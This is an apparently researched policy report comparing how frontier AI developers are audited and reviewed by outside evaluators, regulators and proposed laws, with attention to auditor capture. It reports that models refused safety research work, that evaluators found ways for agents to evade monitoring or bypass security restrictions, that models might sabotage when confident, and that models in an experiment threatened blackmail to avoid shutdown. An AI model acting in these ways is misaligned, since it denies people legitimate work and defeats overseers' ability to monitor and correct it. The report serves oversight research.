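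Those refusals matter even if the models had no hidden motive, because a laboratory that uses AI for safety research needs it to do the work. Anthropic mentioned the institute's finding in its report on Opus 4.6 and wrote that the newer model refused much less often. METR asked why and was satisfied with Anthropic's private explanation, but the public still doesn't know what caused the improvement.

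UK AISI's finding of no sabotage is weaker evidence. The institute says that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch this. Anthropic's tests may miss it too.

Government testers have also found faults that companies fixed quickly. In 2025 the American institute discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for operating a computer on a user's behalf. By OpenAI's account, an attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The institute had early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version. Postponing a launch hurts a developer much more than fixing a clear technical fault, so quick repairs do not show how a company would respond to a finding that justified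 a delay.

### New York's audits of hiring software

The reviews described above all depended on a company's consent, but New York City has required audits of some AI hiring software since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. An employer that uses this software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post a summary of the results.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The employer has to publish the ratio, but the audit law doesn't require any action if the ratio is low.

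For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices telling applicants about the hiring software from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law applies only to software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such software, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues could not calculate a compliance rate. A law that required audits only of AI models above some level of danger, and let developers decide whether their models had reached it, would have the same weakness.

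The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office later examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to a report published in December 2025.

This is the clearest numerical comparison of two reviewers in any of the AI cases. The first reviewer missed nearly everything the second flagged, even though the question was largely whether companies had published what the law required, which is simpler than whether a model is dangerous. The comptroller is a separately elected state official who had no earlier finding to defend and was checking the department's work as well as the employers'. The cases remain "potential" because the comptroller's auditors did not rule on whether each company had broken the law. The gap doesn't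 prove capture, because the department, like the Federal Aviation Administration with the 737 MAX, may have had too little expertise or put too little effort into the job.

### Who set the terms?

In the voluntary cases, companies chose their reviewers or agreed to let them in. Companies with more to hide have less reason to do this, so these cases can't show how often internal reviews go wrong across the industry. METR may have agreed with Anthropic's conclusions because Anthropic's work was sound, or because METR was too friendly or missed the same problems. METR's objections are more informative, because a captured reviewer would have little reason to write that a company's main evidence was inadequate.

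Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews of its reports. It didn't, and it required only one change, which was vaguer wording on a minor point about how it had trained Opus 4.6. METR could also tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. But a veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. In future, METR wants companies to be able to remove only sensitive details.

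In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The pressure came from METR's wish to be useful again, not from offers of money or threats. A reviewer paid from public funds would feel the same pressure if access remained voluntary.

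None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving regulatory capture. No public authority approved a model based on these reviews, and nobody has shown that a company got a reviewer to change a conclusion. The cases do show how a company could influence a review without changing its conclusion, by deciding the review's scope and what the public may read.

The rules on redaction have varied. When METR assessed the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, it could state that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. But in a later study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees for that study, according to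 Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated in November that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI was helping with the research.

That matters because Anthropic had made a similar claim in its August risk report, where it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both statements could be true, since METR's figure covers every cause of faster progress and Anthropic's covers only the help from AI. Readers would need the more detailed estimates to tell whether Anthropic and METR disagreed. Anthropic has said it will publish its own analysis.

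### How access limits what a review can show

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend on how much the auditor has to accept without checking.

- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice here.
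- At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company.
- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted. Nobody yet has the technology and organisation to do this.
- At level 4, which is also beyond current methods, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

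In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, a reviewer with little access would have had to accept the company's first answer to the training question, that the pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. A reviewer with more access could have examined the training records. To rule out deception, that reviewer would also need to know that nobody had altered the records or left some out.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers now, and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Their scale would make it harder for a company to present a short test of one model as an audit of its safety. They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire when those conditions change. For instance, a review of Opus 4.6 should not reassure anyone about a later, more capable model. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other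 organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in seeing more of them. That interest doesn't weaken the point about access, because METR's experience with the staff survey supports it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can get more access by working in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. This would let them examine how a company uses its own models internally, where an AI agent may have far more freedom than a public product. Working on site can also protect secrets, because evaluators can use the company's computers and take little away.

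In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor that activity. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an outsider who only sent questions to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

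METR and Redwood found similar problems at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, in a review separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

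These two exercises are better evidence for having a second assessment than METR's agreement with the risk reports, because the evaluators found specific faults in controls that the developers' own staff had built and were using. The exercises also show why access and publication need separate rules, since the evaluators at OpenAI saw a great deal but the public learned much less than the company did.

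Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments instead of occasional visits, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from the report, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government if the developer failed to act. The developer would also have to publish a plan for dealing with the recommendations, which would make it easier to notice fixes that no one had verified.

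To reassure developers who fear embarrassment or lawsuits, they suggest that a contract could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. This option could undo much of the above, because companies could hold back bad results and publish only good ones, as borrowers can with credit ratings.

Anthropic's newer agreement with METR, announced in October 2026, removes the company's veto over publication. Six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They will not see users' data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to black out information in a few categories fixed in advance.

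Anthropic's arrangement with its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

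## What do current laws and agreements require of internal and outside auditors?

Accenture and METR can examine Anthropic's models because the company invited them. During 2026 American politicians began to press every large developer to accept such examinations, and Illinois made a yearly outside audit a legal duty. The most prominent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has an internal team and an outside auditor check the same controls. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.)

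### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company runs controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
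2. An internal team makes sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

For example, engineers might run a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve gas, while the internal team and the outside auditor each test it with different requests. If the internal team reports that the filter blocks 99% of its test requests and the auditor reports 80%, the directors will see both figures and can ask why they differ. Kofman and Lawarree's scheme depends on this kind of comparison between two auditors who report to the same principal.

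The accord would also give companies something closer to a true internal auditor than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which answers to management. But the internal team must both find problems and make sure they are fixed, so it may end up checking its own repairs. Both auditors would judge only whether the controls work as intended, so they could approve a filter that works as designed but is too weak.

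The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it has no definition of an independent auditor, no required qualifications or methods, no duty to publish the results, no penalty and no agency to supervise compliance. It also gives the board committee no instructions for what to do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

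| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor may start work a month before the company has to have any standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards itself. The last commitment is weaker than the others because companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

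OpenAI has named four outside evaluators and linked them to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will do rather different jobs:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against OpenAI, and check whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
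- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training to help find and correct faults.

Of the four jobs, Transluce's is most clearly a second assessment, because it starts from a check OpenAI's staff have already made. Goodfire's is closer to engineering help. Goodfire will publish its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

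Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture before the accord. Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, leads the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic has suggested that long-term funding for evaluators might come from a shared industry pool or a government-backed fund, but the accord doesn't set up either.

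The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* found that the four commitments go little further than what leading companies had already promised. It said the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set safety standards together could matter more. Competition law might otherwise discourage such meetings. The accord leaves open turning its steps into law later. If Congress does so, the companies' standards will be the obvious first draft, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about companies setting the agenda in this way.

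### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

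The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The engrossed bill, the version that the state Senate passed, contains detailed terms for the audit. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train:

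- The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking.
- The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.
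- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept commitments it wrote for itself. For example, a framework might commit a company to extra safeguards once a model can help a novice complete eight of ten steps in making a pathogen. The auditor can find out whether staff ran the test and whether the model scored seven or eight, but the audit clause doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the threshold should have been five.

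An audit could go further because the same section of the bill forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor has to check compliance with the whole section. An auditor who took this seriously might ask for the evidence behind a claim that a model was safe, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. The developer would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time, so the auditor would be looking for something worse than an honest mistake.

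The publication rule is much stronger than anything in the accord. A developer can redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. However, the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret. The copy that state officials can demand may also have redactions, so no one outside the company and its auditor has a clear right to the full report.

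The bill allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them. These are small sums for a company that could lose $1 billion from a delay. The bill fines only the developer and sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although Kofman and Lawarree's scheme depends on such a penalty.

The ban on payment by results removes the crudest form of pressure on auditors, but they still hope to be rehired the next year, as they did under Gujarat's old system. The Illinois bill already contains part of an alternative, since it requires large developers to pay the state agency a proportional share of the cost of running the law. The agency could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, but the legislature did not ask it to.

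A yearly audit also isn't tied to any release. A developer could launch a model in February and receive the auditor's report on it in December. The bill would give Illinois officials no power to take the model off the market, even if the report were very bad.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report published with a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports but not an outside audit.

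In September 2026 California set rules for who may call themselves an AI auditor. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. A companion law, SB 813, lets auditors seek a higher, voluntary status as "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor of either kind.

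Developers may still want these audits, because an audit can reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm. This incentive could increase the number of audits, but it also encourages developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

Nine days after the laws were signed, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies. California currently has rules for auditors and rules for developers, but it does not require developers to work with those auditors.

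### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. This must include adversarial testing, or trying to make the model misbehave, but the developer's own staff can do it.

The code of practice for these models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further by committing signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that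 follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating an identical test wastes scarce evaluators' time and a company can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model resembles an old one, as Boeing was with MCAS.

The developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, with any available reports from the outside evaluators. If the Commission doubts these reports, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Outside evaluators can't block a release themselves, but the Commission can act on what they report.

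### Testing by the US government

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets companies voluntarily submit their most powerful models to federal agencies for testing up to 30 days before launch. The order cannot be read as creating a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

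As a first step in deciding which models count, Trump's AI executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the standards agency NIST and White House officials 60 days to design a classified process for measuring a model's skill in cyberattacks (Tech Times, *Trump AI Executive Order Signed*, 2026). So the order is mainly about hacking. In August the administration met the largest AI companies to settle how it would treat frontier models, but it was not publishing the framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Without access to the rules, outsiders can't judge the test, and smaller developers may find it harder to prepare.

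The government was already testing models under separate agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards weakened or removed.

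These tests are second assessments because public employees examine the same model as the company's staff and don't depend on the company's fees. But the company can decline to take part, or release the model regardless of the results.

The order's history is also some of the most direct evidence of industry influence on AI approval in the United States. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days. Tech Times, citing Semafor, reports that Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but cancelled after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. Companies wanted 14 days, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, and the final order allowed 30.

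By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this comes close to showing that industry acted to shift policy and succeeded. It is harder to show that the public interest required 90 days. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks argued that even a voluntary delay would help Chinese competitors, and a 30-day test may find most of what a 90-day test would. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI had supported the earlier version.

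### The proposals in Congress

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes two kinds of outside check.

The first resembles the Illinois audit. Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have an independent auditor check their compliance every year and would publish a redacted report.

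The second applies only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough as well as whether the company follows them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer for Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, compares it to a crash test. An ordinary audit would only check that the carmaker had done what it promised.

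The verifier applies the standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is sensible in principle but gives the verifier a lot of freedom. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails. Two careful verifiers could easily differ by that much, and the developer would choose which of them to hire.

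The verifier could not block a model itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that violated an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

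A verifier might conclude that a model's safeguards would probably fail within two years. That would be a serious finding but perhaps not grounds for an emergency order, because inadequate safeguards don't necessarily mean a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such weaknesses earlier.

The bill does more than Illinois does to discipline the assessors. It forbids verifiers to misrepresent anything material in a report, and the government could revoke a bad verifier's licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. But the bill's supporters want verifiers to compete for developers' business. Competition made New York's garages more lenient, and licensing would prevent the same among verifiers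 only if the Department of Commerce noticed lenient verifiers and acted against them.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker proposal, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government would have to prove to a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues the order first and the developer challenges it afterwards. The difference matters most when evidence is incomplete, because under Anthropic's draft the model would stay in use while the government tried to prove its case.

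*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that House Democrat Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks outside audits alone are not enough. Such review would be closer to how the Food and Drug Administration handles medicines. Developers could no longer choose their assessor, but approval would be concentrated in one agency, with the dangers that Ball describes.

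Congress had not passed any of these plans by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also override state laws on outside audits of catastrophic risk, including the one in Illinois. If it passed before 2028, the first mandatory state audits might never take place. The largest developers would instead face a stricter check, but it would depend on a new federal office.

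### How the arrangements compare

The table leaves out the Gottheimer and Anthropic proposals, which are less detailed. Entries in the FRONTIER Act row describe the licensed verifier except where they mention the yearly audit.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | What may it see? | Who receives the findings? | What must the developer publish? | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
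|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | Board committee | Nothing | Only if the company decides to stop |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Whatever the audit reasonably needs | Developer; state officials get a redacted copy | Summary and redacted report | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No outside audit required | – | – | – | Safety framework | No |
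| EU code of practice (voluntary to sign) | Developer | Developer | What the tests need | Developer, then the AI Office | Summaries where needed to reduce risk | Not directly; the Commission can restrict a model |
| US order of 2 June and CAISI tests (voluntary) | Government does the testing | Government | The model, often with weaker safeguards | Government | Nothing | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Unredacted records at any time | Commerce, if the risk is imminent | Redacted report of the separate yearly audit | Yes, if Commerce issues an emergency order |

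CAISI's tests and the outside evaluations under the EU code are true second assessments, because someone else tests the same model and can reach a different answer. The licensed verifier in the FRONTIER Act would also provide one, since it would judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The accord could produce one, but a company could satisfy its wording with a brief review of whether its controls were switched on.

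The Illinois audit and the similar yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act mostly check procedures, while California and New York require only disclosure. A procedural audit can still be useful because it deals largely with facts that auditors can verify from records, and Kofman and Lawarree's scheme works best with such facts. But Illinois requires only an outside auditor, and does not require an internal team to examine the same records and report separately.

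If a developer were covered by both the accord and the Illinois law, the accord would provide the internal team and the board committee, and the law would require a published report and impose a fine for not having an audit. But the developer would still choose the outside auditor, and both auditors would report first to the company, so regulators might not see where the auditors disagreed.

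## What keeps the outside auditor from being captured?

Under most arrangements now in force or pending, the developer chooses its own outside auditor. If that auditor comes to favour the developer, a second assessment can do harm, because directors and the public will mistake its report for independent confirmation. Other industries have tried several safeguards, and people have proposed most of them for AI. Whether they would work depends on the pressures AI auditors face.

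### Few clients, and access as a favour

The market for outside evaluation is tiny. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier model safety. An evaluator that offends one of the few large developers can't easily find another to replace it.

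Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which determines what methods they can use, so a developer can limit what an evaluator finds without threatening anyone. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. By the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

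Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators freedom to report their findings. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators working in their offices, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before, which may be the firms most anxious to be invited back.

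The terms Apollo Research accepted from OpenAI in November are better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, so readers at least know that something is missing. Thezvi welcomes the agreement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

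Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, but only if they feel safe talking. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. That fear could damage an evaluation even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

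### Careers, shares and other business

METR has been unusually open about its ties to AI companies. It disclosed that free use of the companies' products and access to their unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

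Such ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

The companies can also hire their critics. Hashim points out in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in economics, philosophy and political science. Dean Ball, who made the case against a single AI regulator in 2025, joined OpenAI in June 2026. His move doesn't weaken his argument, but an evaluator who hopes for a similar job has a reason not to seem hostile to the companies, even without an offer.

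Many experts also own shares in AI companies. If an auditor held $2 million of a developer's shares and a bad report would lower their price by 5%, publishing it would cost the auditor $100,000. Former employees of private companies can't always sell their shares quickly, so a complete ban on owning shares would exclude many qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest banning direct holdings for the lead auditor and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

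An auditor may also have helped design the controls it is assessing, or sell other services to the developer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the White House accord doesn't rule out either conflict. (Her company, Schellman, sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.) Accenture's position at Anthropic is a clear example. Anthropic (2025) says that about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude under the companies' commercial partnership. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous, they would hurt a product that their colleagues help customers use.

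### The case against the evaluators

Some critics think evaluators are biased against the industry, or in favour of one company. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. These ties nearly made outside evaluators unacceptable to the Trump administration. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". He has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

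An evaluator could favour one company, for example by being too gentle with Anthropic and too harsh with its competitors. A ban on fees would not prevent this, but using several evaluators with different donors and backgrounds would help.

The scientific criticism is stronger. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that many tests of whether models scheme against their users relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* The institute also found that people often exaggerated the results, and it compared this work to research in the 1970s, when excited scientists read too much into stories of chimpanzees using sign language. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, models threatened to blackmail a fictional man who planned to shut them down. Much of the press coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce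 blackmail and had closed off the models' other options. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, defended the experiment as a way to show people what the risks look like.

This criticism can't be dismissed as lobbying, because the institute is itself an evaluator. It applies mainly to tests of a model's intentions, much less to checks of a company's controls. When METR found a setting at Anthropic that let an agent escape monitoring, nobody had to interpret the model's motives. Evaluators also report reassuring findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

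Political pressure could still lead evaluators to soften findings if they fear losing the government's approval, just as they might if they feared losing a client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results. Critics of any political persuasion could then judge whether the auditors had followed their plan.

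### Taking the choice and the payment away from the developer

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields. It concluded that AI auditors need to be chosen and paid independently of the companies they audit, and that they need access, clear standards and published reports. It gives the example of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which hired a consulting firm to audit it. HireVue controlled publication of the audit, so it could influence what the public learned.

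A regulator could instead charge every developer a levy, pay auditors from the pooled money, and assign an auditor to each developer. It should choose the auditors at random from those qualified, because a developer could lobby an official who made the assignments. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this approach, although it tested central payment and random assignment together with other changes.

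An audit fund's independence depends as much on who controls it as on who pays into it. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposed in 2025 that the leading companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. If five developers contributed equally, one that disliked a report could withdraw only a fifth of the fund. But all five would prefer lenient auditors, so they could still choose them if they ran the fund together.

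Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay the auditors, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive weakens for the largest disasters because insurance policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount from a $1 billion accident as from a $100 billion catastrophe, so it has no financial reason to pay for an audit that would only reduce the damage from $100 billion to $1 billion. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

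### Limiting one client's share of revenue

In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees.

Few AI auditors could stay under those limits. If an evaluator's only clients were five frontier developers that each paid it $2 million, each would provide 20% of its revenue. The evaluator would need another $10 million from elsewhere to cut each developer's share to 10%, or about $3.3 million to cut it to 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on work for smaller AI companies.

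Developers' concern for secrecy could make the problem worse. Reuters reported that they have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A small evaluator that accepted this condition might have only one client at a time.

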